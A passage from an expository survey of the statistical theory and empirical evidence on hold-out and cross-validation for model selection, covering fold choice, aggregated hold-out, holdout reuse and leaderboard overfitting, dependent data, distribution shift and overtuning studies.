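For this reason, van der Vaart and colleagues assume that the validation part is at least a fixed fraction of the data. Two-fold and ten-fold cross-validation satisfy this, but leave-one-out cross-validation, which trains on all examples but one and validates on that one, does not. With n1 = 1, the remainder is of order log K however large the dataset is. They note that leave-one-out also gives unbiased risk estimates but that their methods cannot analyse it.

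A better analysis would have to show that averaging n single losses reduces their noise. This is hard because the n models share almost all of their training data, and each example is the validation point for one model and a training point for all the others. Suppose 10,000 labels are fair coin tosses that happen to split evenly, and a classifier always predicts the more common label in its training data. Leaving out an example makes the opposite label more common, so the classifier is wrong every time, and leave-one-out estimates its error rate at 100% instead of 50%.

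Removing a single example completely changes this classifier's predictions. A stable procedure's predictions do not change so drastically. Arlot and Celisse describe 1999 work by Kearns and Ron linking the performance of leave-one-out in classification to stability. Kearns and Ron called their results "sanity-check bounds" because they concern the worst case.

### The number of folds

Arlot and Lerasle (2012), in *Choice of V for V-Fold Cross-Validation in Least-Squares Density Estimation*, prove stronger results for the specific problem of estimating a probability density with histograms or similar models under squared error. In this setting, the cross-validation score equals the full-data training loss plus an explicit penalty. Their oracle inequality compares the winner, retrained on all n examples, with the best model trained on all n, and it holds for any number of folds, including leave-one-out.

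Bias is one of two quantities in their analysis that depend on V. Each fold's model is trained on a fraction (V − 1)/V of the data, so cross-validation overstates, by a factor of V/(V − 1), the part of the error that comes from estimating parameters. The overstatement is 100% for two folds, 25% for five and 11% for ten, and it penalises large models too heavily. V/(V − 1) is also the leading factor in the oracle inequality, up to a term that vanishes, so the bound approaches the oracle's loss only if V grows with the sample. An older correction removes the bias by adding the full-data model's average loss on the whole dataset and subtracting the fold-trained models' average loss on the same data. The leading factor then tends to 1 for every V.

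The other quantity is the variance of the difference between two models' scores. With the correction, it equals

a + (1 + 4/(V − 1) − 1/n) · b,

where a and b depend on the two models and the sample size but not on V. The factor in front of b is about 5 for two folds, 2 for five, 1.4 for ten and 1 for leave-one-out. Most of the possible reduction therefore comes from the first few folds. The step from this variance to the quality of selection rests on a heuristic argument, which Arlot and Lerasle tested in simulations.

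They generated 10,000 datasets of 500 observations from each of two densities, one piecewise linear and the other with four narrow peaks. The candidates were histograms with two different bin widths. The table shows the average ratio of the selected model's loss to the oracle's.

| Folds | Corrected, linear | Corrected, peaks | Uncorrected, linear | Uncorrected, peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.21 | 2.39 | 6.41 | 2.05 |
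| 5 | 7.47 | 2.16 | 6.27 | 2.05 |
| 10 | 6.89 | 2.11 | 6.24 | 2.05 |
| 500 (leave-one-out) | 6.35 | 2.06 | 6.34 | 2.06 |

The corrected version improves with more folds, as predicted, with the largest gain between two and five. The uncorrected version hardly changes. In these simulations a heavier penalty on large models helped, and multiplying the leave-one-out penalty by about 2.5 for the linear density and 1.4 for the peaks worked best. Two-fold cross-validation has the noisiest scores but also the largest bias towards small models, and the two effects nearly cancel. Removing the bias therefore made selection worse here, even though it improves the theoretical guarantee. The ratios are also far above 1, so a leading factor close to 1 is a poor guide to performance on samples of this size.

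### Averaging the winners of several splits

A team can also select a winner on each split and average the winners' predictions, instead of averaging the scores across splits and selecting once. Maillard, Arlot and Lerasle call this aggregated hold-out, or agghoo, and give its first theoretical guarantees in *Aggregated Hold-Out*. The winners may have different configurations, and the team does not retrain them.

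The guarantee for convex risks takes one line. If f₁, …, f_V are the winners on V splits, then

R((f₁ + … + f_V)/V) ≤ (R(f₁) + … + R(f_V))/V.

Each winner on the right is an ordinary hold-out winner, so if all the training parts have the same size, the winners all have the same expected risk. Agghoo's expected risk is then at most that of a single-split winner, and any oracle inequality for the expected risk of a single-split winner also applies to agghoo with any number of splits. This argument requires the risk to be convex in the predictions. It does not justify averaging the selected hyperparameters, because the risk may not be convex in those.

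The paper combines this argument with a new hold-out bound for kernel regression that requires neither bounded outcomes nor bounded predictions. For median regression, the remainder is of order (log n)^(3/2)/n when the data are split equally, the number of penalties grows no faster than a power of n, and the smallest penalty is of order 1/√n. The oracle is still the best model trained on n0 examples.

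Classification error is not convex, so the paper replaces the average with a majority vote. With two labels, the vote can differ from the Bayes classifier only where at least half of the winners differ from it. The vote's excess risk is therefore at most twice the winners' average excess risk. Under the margin condition, the resulting oracle inequality has a leading factor of 3 and a remainder of the same order in n1 as for a single split. The 3 could be replaced by any number above 2, but this argument cannot give a smaller factor.

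These results show only that averaging is about as safe as a single split, but in experiments it does better. The next table gives results for two regression problems, averaged over 1,000 datasets of 500 examples each. The first problem is the smooth function described earlier, and the second is a function of two inputs with a discontinuity at the origin. Every method trained on 80% of the data in each split. The figures are the excess over the expected absolute error of the oracle trained on all 500 examples, in thousandths, with margins of error between 0.2 and 0.5.

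| Method | Splits | Smooth function | Discontinuous function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agghoo, random splits | 5 | 2.48 | 0.94 |
| Agghoo, random splits | 10 | 1.93 | 0.08 |
| Agghoo, five folds | 5 | 1.95 | 0.32 |
| Average the selected penalties, then retrain | 10 | 1.47 | 3.66 |
| Cross-validation on bootstrap samples, then average | 10 | 3.54 | 3.64 |

On the discontinuous function, agghoo with ten splits matched the oracle to within the margin of error. This is possible because an average of models, unlike a selected model, can beat the oracle on some datasets. Agghoo also clearly beat ordinary cross-validation with retraining on this function. On the smooth function, the two methods were indistinguishable at ten splits, and averaging the penalties did better than either. The paper suggests that this problem was so easy that single retrained models were hard to improve on.

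Agghoo needs more training data per split than cross-validation with retraining, because it never trains its final models on the held-out data. It did much worse than cross-validation on the smooth function when the training share was 50% or less. The paper recommends at least ten splits with 80% of the data for training.

A third experiment used nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an input by a vote among the k closest training examples. With ten or more splits, majority voting chose k better than cross-validation, but both had at least four times the oracle's excess risk of 0.0034. Cross-validation on bootstrap samples, which draw examples with replacement, had an excess risk of 0.072. Copies of the same example often landed in both the training and validation parts. A classifier with k = 1 labels those validation copies correctly, so cross-validation often chose k = 1.

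Agghoo takes about as much training as cross-validation with the same splits. For the team with 100 classifiers, ten splits would mean 1,000 training runs, and each prediction could then require running ten models. Kernel regressions don't require running ten models per prediction, because averaging their coefficients produces a single model.

### Declaring one model better than another

Teams also use cross-validation to claim that one learning procedure beats another, usually with a confidence interval for the difference in their scores. Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2026) prove in *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation* that the conditions behind the standard interval can fail even when both procedures are stable and the data are ideal. In their simulations, the intervals were too narrow when this happened.

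The theory behind these intervals requires n·γ/σ² to tend to zero, where σ² measures how much the loss varies from one fresh example to another. The centred loss is the loss minus its mean over fresh examples, and γ is the average squared change in the centred loss from replacing one training example. In a comparison of two procedures, σ² and γ both refer to the difference between their losses. Two similar procedures have a small γ but also a small σ², so their similarity alone does not make the ratio small.

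Soft-thresholding, a close relative of the lasso, is an example where the condition fails. It moves each least-squares coefficient towards zero by λ/n and sets coefficients smaller than λ/n in absolute value to zero. Two fits with λ = √n and λ = √n + 1, which are 300 and 301 for 90,000 training examples, differ by about 1/n in each nonzero coefficient, so σ² is of order 1/n².

When an input's true coefficient is zero, its least-squares estimate varies over a range of order 1/√n, which is also the size of the threshold. Replacing one training example moves the estimate by about 1/n, so the estimate crosses the threshold with probability of order 1/√n. When it does, the difference between the two fits changes by about 1/n. This makes γ of order 1/n^2.5, and n·γ/σ² grows like √n instead of shrinking.

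Bayle and colleagues prove that the ratio grows at least this fast for both soft-thresholding and the lasso whenever at least one true coefficient is zero. For either procedure on its own, the ratio tends to zero. In simulations with ten-fold cross-validation and between 100 and 100,000 examples, the standard variance estimate for the comparison was too low, and it stayed too low as the number of examples grew. Ridge regression did not have this problem because its coefficients change smoothly and γ fell like 1/n⁴. The paper leaves open whether the intervals are always invalid when the condition fails.

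A narrow interval that excludes zero is therefore weak evidence that one procedure is better, unless someone has checked that the comparison itself is stable. The result matters less for selection, because choosing the wrong one of two nearly identical lasso fits barely increases prediction error.

Bayle and colleagues also give a safer but wider interval. It runs from the lowest to the highest difference allowed by separate 97.5% intervals for the two procedures. If each separate interval is valid, this covers the true difference at least 95% of the time in large samples. It is wider because it doesn't account for the tendency of similar models to fail on the same examples. If two error rates each have a standard deviation of 0.27 points and their difference has a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the safer interval extends 1.2 points either way, while an interval based on the difference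 would extend 0.2 points.

The team with 100 classifiers can avoid the stability condition if it only wants to compare two trained models. On a single split, both models are fixed once training ends, so an ordinary confidence interval for their mean difference in loss is valid given enough fresh labelled examples. The interval applies only to those two models and does not show which procedure would do better on another training set.

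## Validation data that were reused, dependent or drawn from another distribution

After seeing the validation losses, the team with 100 classifiers might design a 101st, score it on the same 10,000 examples, and continue in this way. The comparison between winner and oracle still holds as long as every validation loss is close to the corresponding risk. But Hoeffding's inequality no longer guarantees this, because it requires each candidate to be a fixed function given the training data, and the 101st classifier also depends on the validation examples through the losses the team has seen. A large gap between its validation loss and its risk may therefore no longer be unlikely, and the union bound cannot solve this problem.

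### How reuse leads to overfitting

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple attack. In a two-label problem, a classifier that labels every input at random has a risk of 50%. An analyst scores k such classifiers, keeps those with a validation loss of at most 50%, and takes their majority vote. Each of the remaining classifiers agrees with the validation labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages, so its validation loss falls below 50% by an amount of order √(k/n1).

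With 1,000 random classifiers and 10,000 examples, the vote's validation loss is about 43%, while its risk is 50%. If the analyst had fixed all 1,001 classifiers beforehand, all 1,001 validation losses would be within 2.3 points of the corresponding risks with probability 95%. Here the vote's validation loss is about 7 points below its risk, and it would nearly always be lower than that of a useful classifier with a risk of 45%.

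An analyst can also overfit the holdout sample without trying to cheat. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 holdout examples and 10,000 input variables, none of which were related to the labels. The analyst kept variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both samples and was large enough in both. A classifier built from the 500 of these with the strongest training correlations was over 63% accurate on the holdout sample but 50% accurate on fresh data. Cross-validation would not have prevented this, because the analyst would still have chosen the variables and tested the classifier on the same data.

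### Which practices keep the list fixed

Krishnamurthy (2017, *Lecture 8*) states that choosing all the candidates up front is safe, but alternating between choosing and evaluating them risks overfitting the validation set. The table applies this rule to common practices.

| Practice | List fixed beforehand? | What the union bound must count |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed grid, or settings drawn at random | yes | the models trained |
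| Saved checkpoints of one run | yes | the checkpoints |
| Stopping a run when validation loss rises | yes | the checkpoints of the full run |
| Cutting the learning rate when validation loss stalls | no | the checkpoints of every possible schedule |
| Guided search over a fixed grid | no | the whole grid |
| Repeated redesign by people | no | every design that the results could have led to |

The guarantee still holds under early stopping because the validation loss affects only how many checkpoints the team sees, not what they contain. It compares the selected checkpoint with those saved before the run stopped. This argument doesn't cover a rule that uses the validation loss to change the learning rate, since that changes the later checkpoints.

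Guided search uses earlier validation losses to decide which setting to try next. If the grid and the random seeds are fixed in advance, the model at every grid point is fixed too, and the bound holds with a log K term in which K is the size of the whole grid. For a grid of 10,000 points, the bound on the shortfall is 0.051, even if the search tries only 100 of them. When people redesign models themselves, there is no such grid, so the possible models must be counted another way.

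### Counting what a search could have proposed

Suppose a search picks each new model by a deterministic rule that uses only the training data and the answers received so far. If every answer is one bit, such as whether the latest model beat the current best, there is one possible first model, at most two possible second models, at most four possible third models, and so on. Across all possible sequences of answers, the search could propose fewer than 2^T different models in T evaluations. With b bits per answer, the limit is 2^(bT).

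The training data and the rule determine this whole tree of possible models, so each model in it is a fixed function. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies to each, and the union bound covers the tree. The effect is to replace log K with bT log 2. With probability at least 1 − η,

R(k̂) ≤ R* + B √(2(bT log 2 + log(2/η))/n1),

where R* is the lowest risk among the models the search actually evaluated. For T = 100, b = 1, n1 = 10,000 and η = 0.05, the bound on the shortfall is about 0.12, compared with 0.041 for 100 fixed candidates.

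The bound now depends on the number of evaluations itself rather than on its logarithm, and it also increases with the detail of each answer. An exact error count on 10,000 examples can take 10,001 values, or about 13.3 bits, which raises the bound to 0.43.

The rule may use random numbers if they do not depend on the validation data, because the argument holds for each possible draw of those numbers. The argument also applies to people, as long as the answers are their only source of information about the validation examples. A team that looks through the misclassified images learns far more than the count allows for.

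Dwork and colleagues prove that if an analysis goes wrong with probability at most β for every fixed input, and earlier answers can lead to at most N different inputs, it goes wrong with probability at most Nβ. Their SparseValidate algorithm answers yes-or-no questions about the holdout data, where "yes" means that a check has failed, and stops after a set number of yeses. Limiting the yeses limits the number of possible series of answers, and so keeps N small.

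The same idea helps when each answer is a yes or no to whether a new model beats all earlier ones. If 100 equally good models arrive in random order, this happens only about five times on average, counting the first model. Across all possible sequences of answers, a search that stops at the fifth "yes" could propose at most about 79 million models in 100 evaluations. This is far fewer than 2^100 and lowers the bound from 0.12 to 0.07.

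*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), an earlier paper by the same group, mentions a related approach by Russo and Zou. They bound the mutual information between the dataset and the output of the analysis, which gives a guarantee that holds on average.

Fresh data avoid the problem. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) takes this approach for agents that propose changes to themselves, freezing each proposed update before collecting a new audit sample and dividing the failure probability among the updates and the metrics. But when the total number of examples is fixed, using fresh data for each model leaves fewer examples per model. If the team divided its 10,000 examples into 100 batches and used each batch for one model, the bound would be 0.41, about the same as for reusing all the examples and reporting exact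 error counts.

### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues also propose Thresholdout, which limits what an analyst can learn by adding noise. The analyst has full access to the training data but can query the holdout data only through the algorithm. Each query is a function with values between 0 and 1, such as a model's loss, and the analyst wants its mean over the true distribution. The algorithm handles a query as follows:

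1. It computes the function's average on the training data and on the holdout data.
2. If the two differ by less than a slightly noisy threshold, it returns the training average.
3. Otherwise, it returns the holdout average plus noise, deducts one from a budget, and draws new noise for the threshold.
4. Once the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The noise makes the answers *differentially private*, which means that replacing any one holdout example changes the probability of any set of answers by at most a small factor. This property also holds for everything the analyst derives from the answers, including later models. These models cannot be closely adapted to the particular holdout examples, so their holdout averages stay close to their true means.

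Suppose the analyst asks m questions with a budget of J. If the holdout sample has at least order √J · log m/τ² examples, ignoring further logarithmic factors, then with high probability every answer given before the budget runs out is within τ of the truth. The number of questions can therefore grow exponentially with the size of the holdout sample, as long as few of them expose overfitting. For m questions fixed in advance, order log m/τ² examples are enough.

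The constants in the proof are far too large for practical use. For 100 questions, a budget of 5, an accuracy of 0.1 and a failure probability of 5%, they require about 6.9 million holdout examples, while 415 are enough for 100 questions fixed in advance. Dwork and colleagues used a threshold of 0.04 and much less noise than the proof requires in their simulation, and Thresholdout still prevented the false 63% accuracy. When 20 of the variables were related to the labels, the analyst still found a good classifier.

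Another difficulty is that evaluating a neural network with a training error of 2% and a risk of 8% uses one unit of the budget every time, even if the holdout data had no influence on the network. Dwork and colleagues note that the first guess need not come from the training data, so a second holdout sample could supply it.

### The Ladder

A leaderboard needs an accurate score only for the best submission so far, and Blum and Hardt's Ladder mechanism takes advantage of this. The leaderboard displays one score for each participant and replaces it only when a new submission's validation loss is below it by more than a step h. The new score is that loss rounded to a multiple of h.

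The guarantee again comes from counting. Losses lie between 0 and 1, so the score can change at most about 1/h times. A list of when the score changed and to what value captures everything a participant has learned from k submissions, and it takes about (1/h) · log₂(4k/h) bits. A smaller h shows the score more precisely but reveals more information. The best choice of h keeps the displayed score within order (log(k·n1)/n1)^(1/3) of the lowest true risk so far. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can do better than order √(log k/n1), even for classifiers fixed in advance.

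To select a model, the participant can keep the last submission that lowered the score. If every possible submission has a validation loss within t of its risk, the shortfall is at most 2t + 1.5h. With 10,000 examples and a failure probability of 5%, the best step gives a limit of about 0.27 for 100 submissions and 0.35 for a million. A one-bit answer per submission gives a tighter limit of 0.12 for 100 submissions, but its limit for a million is far above 1 and therefore uninformative.

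Earlier work showed, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient algorithm can accurately answer many more than n1² questions when each may depend on earlier answers. The Ladder avoids this limit because it doesn't estimate the risk of submissions that fail to improve on the best so far. Its guarantee assumes that each participant has only one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), if someone has M accounts, the sample size needed for an error of ε rises to M/ε³, up to logarithmic factors.

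Blum and Hardt tested a version of the Ladder without a preset step, which updates the score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference in loss. This rule is a heuristic, because the standard error is calculated as if the submissions didn't depend on the validation data. The majority-vote attack barely affected this version's scores, but it strongly biased those given by the scoring system of Kaggle, a company that hosts prediction competitions. They also replayed 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle competition. The Ladder changed only a few places in the top ten, but the original leaderboard had shown little overfitting anyway.

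That competition was typical. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public rankings with final rankings on separate data in more than 100 Kaggle competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Blum and Hardt suggest one explanation: participants who react only to clear improvements are effectively using the Ladder.

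### Leaderboards with several criteria

This explanation is weaker when a benchmark can rank models in more than one way. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) studies leaderboards that score models on d criteria and let users choose how to weight them. The best score on a single criterion can improve by a fixed margin only a limited number of times, but with several criteria, a model can be best under a new weighting without improving the old records.

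Suppose three models have losses of (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1) on two criteria. The second beats the first when the criteria count equally, because its average loss is 0.4 rather than 0.5. The third then beats both when only the second criterion counts. The longest possible sequence of such winners can grow exponentially with d, and each new winner can reveal more about the test data.

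Allouah and Duchi prove that, for a fixed accuracy, the test set must grow like log k with the number of submissions k if d is fixed. Once d is a large enough multiple of log k, the test set must grow like √k, the same order as for answering k arbitrary questions that depend on earlier answers. Revealing only the name of an approximately best model does not remove this requirement. Their Frontier Ladder comes close to the best possible sample size when d is small. It adds noise and keeps a new set of scores only if they improve on the best value by a margin under some weighting.

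They also attacked four language-model benchmarks. For each submission, they randomly chose which of two models would answer each prompt, and they then combined the promising submissions by majority vote into a final one. In one setup, the attacker saw a submission's score on each task unless an earlier submission had done at least as well on every task. In the other, the attacker saw only the overall score, and only when it set a new record.

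Averaged over the benchmarks, the final submission ranked first on the reused data in 95% of trials with task scores and 49% of trials with overall records. It never ranked first on the held-out data. On one benchmark, revealing only improvements of more than half a point cut these false wins from 93% to 67% of trials with task scores and from 56% to 8% with overall records. The attacks used thousands of submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development has this problem.

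### Validation examples that depend on one another

Hoeffding's inequality also fails if the validation examples are not independent. Suppose the team's 10,000 images are 100 frames from each of 100 videos, and every classifier is either right or wrong on a whole video. The sample then contains only 100 independent results, and the bound on the shortfall rises from 0.041 to 0.41. Putting frames of the same video in both the training and validation parts is worse still, because classifiers can then lower their validation loss by memorising the training videos.

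In a time series, each observation usually depends on those before it, so the validation data also depend on the training data. *Hold-out estimates of prediction models for Markov processes* (Garnier, Langhendries and Rynkiewicz, 2022) proves oracle inequalities for this case. Its models predict the next value from a fixed number of past values, and the validation data are the observations that follow the training period.

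Instead of independence, they assume a stationary Markov chain that is *uniformly ergodic*. In a Markov chain, the distribution of the next state depends only on the current state. Uniform ergodicity means that the distribution of the chain's state approaches its long-run distribution exponentially fast, with the same bound for every starting state. The *mixing time*, t_mix, is the number of steps after which the probability of any event is within 1/4 of its long-run value, whatever the starting state.

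The proof leaves out the first g validation observations, which changes the average loss by at most g/n1 because losses are at most 1. After those g steps the chain is almost independent of the training data, and the remaining dependence changes any probability by at most 2 · 2^(−g/t_mix). A version of Hoeffding's inequality for Markov chains, with n1 divided by a multiple of t_mix, applies to the other observations. The analyst still validates on all the observations, since only the proof leaves any out.

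The resulting bound on the expected shortfall is of order √(t_mix log K/n1). The constants are large. For 100 candidates and 10,000 observations, the bound is 0.17 when t_mix is 1 and 0.53 when it is 10, compared with 0.015 for independent data.

Garnier and colleagues also obtain the faster rates for predicting a discrete state under a margin condition. The leading factor is slightly above 1, and the remainder has the same exponent in n1 as for independent examples. As before, the analyst doesn't need to know the noise level. They show that almost every two-state chain satisfies the strongest form of the margin condition, which gives a remainder of order 1/n1. However, the constant can be very large if the two possible next states are almost equally likely after some state.

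These results concern the loss under the chain's long-run distribution. A series with a trend or a lasting change of regime has no such distribution, and models that did well last year may do badly next year.

### When deployment differs from validation

More generally, let Q(k) be the expected validation loss of candidate k, and let R(k) be its risk where the team will use it. Write Δ for the largest difference |Q(k) − R(k)| over the candidates. If every validation loss lies within t of Q(k), then

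R(k̂) ≤ Q(k̂) + Δ ≤ Q(k*) + 2t + Δ ≤ R* + 2t + 2Δ.

The extra term is twice the largest difference between the two risks. More validation data reduce t but leave Δ unchanged.

A shift that changes every candidate's risk by the same amount does no harm to the selection, because it doesn't change their ranking. The difference between the largest and smallest values of R(k) − Q(k) can therefore replace the term 2Δ. If deployment raises every classifier's error rate by 5 percentage points, this difference is zero, while 2Δ is 10 points.

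The ranking of models can reverse when the validation data come from a different distribution than the data the model will be used on. For example, the validation images might be 90% daytime and 10% night-time, although the team will use the classifier equally by day and by night.

| Classifier | Error by day | Error by night | Expected validation loss | Risk in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 24% | 6.0% | 14% |
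| B | 7% | 11% | 7.4% | 9% |

A does better in validation, although B is 5 points better in use. More validation data make choosing A more likely. If the classifiers err independently, B is selected by luck about a third of the time with 100 validation examples, while A is almost always selected with 10,000.

If the team knows the proportions in use, it can give day and night images equal total weight. The weighted validation loss is then an unbiased estimate of the risk in use, as long as the day images and the night images are each typical. The uneven weights reduce the effective sample size from 10,000 to 3,600. The team could instead use a small sample from the right distribution, since 500 labelled images with the correct mix would identify B about 99% of the time.

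### When the validation loss is not the quantity of interest

The same derivation applies if the examples come from the right distribution but the team measures the wrong loss. Q(k) is then the expected value of the measured loss, and R(k) is the expected value of the loss the team cares about.

Log loss and error rate can rank two classifiers differently. Suppose there are two labels, and one classifier always gives the correct label a probability of 0.6. It never makes an error, but its log loss is 0.51. A second classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on 95% of inputs and 0.1 on the rest. Its error rate is 5% and its log loss is 0.12, so selection by log loss picks the classifier that makes more errors.

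A mismatch can also arise when a model carries out several steps and each step is scored separately during validation. Wang and colleagues give an example with three coefficients whose true values are 1/2, −1 and 1/2. The final output is the first coefficient minus twice the second plus the third, which is 3. If a model estimates each coefficient separately with an error variance of 1, the average squared error is 1 per coefficient but 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 for the output.

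Replacing all three estimates with their average reduces the variance to 1/3 and makes the average squared bias 1/2, so the error per coefficient falls to 5/6. But the weights 1, −2 and 1 add up to zero, so the output is always 0 and its squared error is 9. Validation on individual coefficients would choose the averaged version, even though its output has a larger error.

In experiments with small transformers on symbolic tasks, Wang and colleagues found that sharing components between layers improved single steps when the model received the correct preceding state. When the model continued from its own predictions, they found no statistically clear improvement in the final output. Scoring the complete computation on the validation examples would remove the extra term.

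## Shortfalls measured in experiments

On real data nobody knows the candidates' risks, so experimenters estimate the shortfall by scoring every candidate on a test set not used for training or selection. The gap they measure often differs slightly from the one that oracle inequalities bound.

### Three gaps that a test set can estimate

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, compare the selected configuration (a choice of value for every hyperparameter) with three different rivals. Suppose a search tries these configurations in order:

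| Configuration | Validation loss | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 8.5% |
| Second | 11% | 8.0% |
| Third | 9% | 9.0% |

The search returns the third configuration. A leader is a configuration that had the lowest validation loss at some stage of the search, and *overtuning* is the gap in risk between the returned configuration and the best earlier leader. Only the first configuration had led before, so the overtuning is 0.5 points. The *trajectory test regret* is the gap to the best configuration tried, here the second, so it is 1 point. The *oracle test regret* is the gap to the best configuration in the whole search space. If that is an untried configuration with a risk of 7.5%, the oracle test regret is 1.5 points.

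The trajectory test regret matches the shortfall, because the oracle is the best of the trained candidates. Despite its name, the oracle test regret matches the shortfall only if every setting in the space counts as a candidate, as in the covering-number bounds, and Schneider and colleagues consider this regret generally impractical to compute. Overtuning can be zero even when the shortfall is large, because it ignores good configurations that never had the lowest validation loss so far in the search. In a random search over 500 configurations, only about seven ever do.

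Experiments that estimate the oracle's risk R* from test losses tend to overstate the shortfall. The lowest of K test losses tends to lie below R*, just as the lowest validation loss does, so the measured shortfall is too large on average. If 500 configurations all had a risk of 20% and erred independently on 5,000 test examples, the lowest test error would be about 18.3%. The measured shortfall would then be about 1.7 points, although the true one was zero. The bias is smaller when the configurations err on many of the same examples. It is also smaller for overtuning, which takes the minimum over only a handful of leaders.

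### How often tuning goes wrong

Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven public collections of tuning runs, which cover neural networks, boosted trees and simpler learners. Each run had between about 29 and 62,208 configurations. All the runs used random search or a fixed grid, so the validation losses did not influence which configurations were tried next.

Runs are compared by dividing overtuning by the improvement in test error from the first configuration to the best leader. If the first configuration has a test error of 30%, the best leader 20% and the final choice 22%, the ratio is 0.2, meaning that tuning lost a fifth of the possible improvement. A ratio above 1 means that the final choice has a higher test error than the first configuration.

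They left out the 38.5% of runs in which tuning improved the test result by less than 0.001, because the ratio is unstable there. About 60% of the remaining runs showed no overtuning, and 70% lost less than a tenth of the possible gain. About 10% ended up worse than the first configuration. That 10% may be too low, because the excluded runs can include some in which the first configuration stayed the best leader and the search moved on to a worse one. But a ratio above 1 may also be harmless when there was little to gain.

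The amount of overtuning varied widely between collections. FCNet, which contains evaluations of 62,208 neural-network configurations on each of four regression datasets, showed almost none. In TabRepo, which has about 200 configurations per learner, more than half of the runs showed some overtuning, and more than 15% ended up worse than they began. The collections differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of K, but a long list of candidates evidently need not cause much harm.

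### What changed the shortfall

In a 2024 study, Nagler and colleagues ran 14,400 random searches of 500 configurations each. The searches covered every combination of four learners, three performance measures, three dataset sizes and four ways of splitting the data, with ten repetitions on each of ten two-label problems. The experimenters retrained each configuration on all n examples before scoring it on 5,000 test examples.

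Schneider and colleagues fitted a regression to the trajectory test regret at the end of these searches. Because the design is balanced, its coefficients give the average regret at each level of a factor:

| Factor | Level | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Examples, n | 500 | 0.0157 |
| | 1,000 | 0.0104 |
| | 5,000 | 0.0055 |
| Splits | one 80/20 hold-out | 0.0152 |
| | five 80/20 hold-outs | 0.0098 |
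| | 5-fold cross-validation | 0.0094 |
| | 5-fold, repeated five times | 0.0078 |
| Learner | elastic net | 0.0048 |
| | XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.0089 |
| | CatBoost (boosted trees) | 0.0116 |
| | neural network | 0.0169 |

Ten times as much data reduced the regret by a factor of 2.9, which is much closer to the 3.2 expected from the slow rate, 1/√n1, than to the 10 expected from the fast rate. The true shortfall may shrink faster than the measured regret, because the upward bias from the test set stays the same as n grows.

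Going from one hold-out split to five cut the regret by about a third, although each split still validated on only a fifth of the data. The 2006 theorem does not account for this reduction. Going from five splits to 25 helped much less, in line with Arlot and Lerasle's finding that the first few folds bring most of the benefit.

The basic guarantee does not depend on the learner, yet the neural network's regret was more than three times the elastic net's. The regression leaves out interactions between factors, so it predicts regret poorly for particular combinations. For example, it predicts a regret of −0.7 points for the elastic net with 5,000 examples, repeated cross-validation and accuracy as the measure, although regret cannot be negative.

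Longer searches made overtuning more likely, but the effect levelled off about three-quarters of the way through the 500 evaluations. In Nagler's shorter runs of 250 evaluations, a guided search called HEBO had a regret 0.0021 lower than random search. Schneider and colleagues take this as a sign that HEBO finds configurations that generalise better. Lower regret alone is not enough evidence for that, because the two methods try different configurations, and a search whose candidates are all alike has a low regret even if they are all bad. Schneider and colleagues warn in an appendix against comparing searches by regret without also comparing their final test results.

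Drawing a new random split for every configuration also lowered the regret by 0.0057 in one setting, which used a single hold-out split and the area under the ROC curve as the measure. Across all settings, however, it made overtuning slightly more common.

### Learners that fit noisy labels perfectly

Modern learners often fit every training label, including the wrong ones, so training error cannot rank them. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) measures how well hold-out validation works when the validation labels are noisy too.

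In the first experiment, Nikolaou trained each of 19 configurations 12 times on each of five datasets, each time on a random half of a training pool with freshly corrupted labels. Only configurations that fitted their training labels perfectly could be selected. Hold-out used either a separate validation set of 113 to 359 examples, with labels corrupted in the same way, or a random 40 of those examples. Regret is the chosen configuration's average error on clean test labels minus that of the configuration with the lowest average error, so the benchmark is the best configuration on average rather than the best single trained model.

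When 20% or 30% of labels were flipped at random, hold-out's regret was 0.0031 with the full validation set and 0.0094 with 40 examples. Random flips do not change the expected ranking of the candidates, but they bring their scores closer together. With two labels and a flip rate of ρ, a classifier with a clean error rate e has an expected validation error of

ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e.

At a flip rate of ρ = 0.3, a difference of 5 points between two classifiers shrinks to 2 points. Detecting the smaller difference takes at least six times as many validation examples, before allowing for the extra variance. When the flip rate depended on the class, the regrets rose to 0.0051 and 0.0136.

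Nikolaou's alternative uses no validation labels. It measures *expressed information*, the entropy of a candidate's prediction at an input as the training sample varies. The entropy is zero if every training sample leads to the same prediction. The rule averages this entropy over unlabelled inputs and selects the candidate with the lowest average. With a single dataset, the analyst splits the data in half and trains one copy of each candidate on each half. The estimated entropy is zero where the two copies agree and a fixed positive amount where they disagree, so the rule picks the candidate whose copies disagree on the fewest inputs.

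This works if each candidate's most common prediction, over possible training samples, matches the Bayes classifier's. All of its excess risk then comes from departures from that prediction, which disagreement detects. In a synthetic task with 4,096 training examples, copies of a random forest disagreed on 1.4% of inputs, and the forest's excess risk was 0.5 points. For a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example, the figures were 29.5% and 12.4 points.

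In the first experiment, the label-free rule had a regret of 0.0010 under random flips. Its advantage over hold-out was clear with 40 validation examples but within the margin of error with the full set. A second experiment gave each method one noisy dataset and six candidates, and refitted the chosen candidate on all the training data. Over 225 cases, the average regret was 0.0136 for hold-out, 0.0055 for the label-free rule and 0.0056 for 5-fold cross-validation, which took four times as much computation as the label-free rule. Even hold-out's regret was far below the 0.085 that picking a candidate at random would have given.

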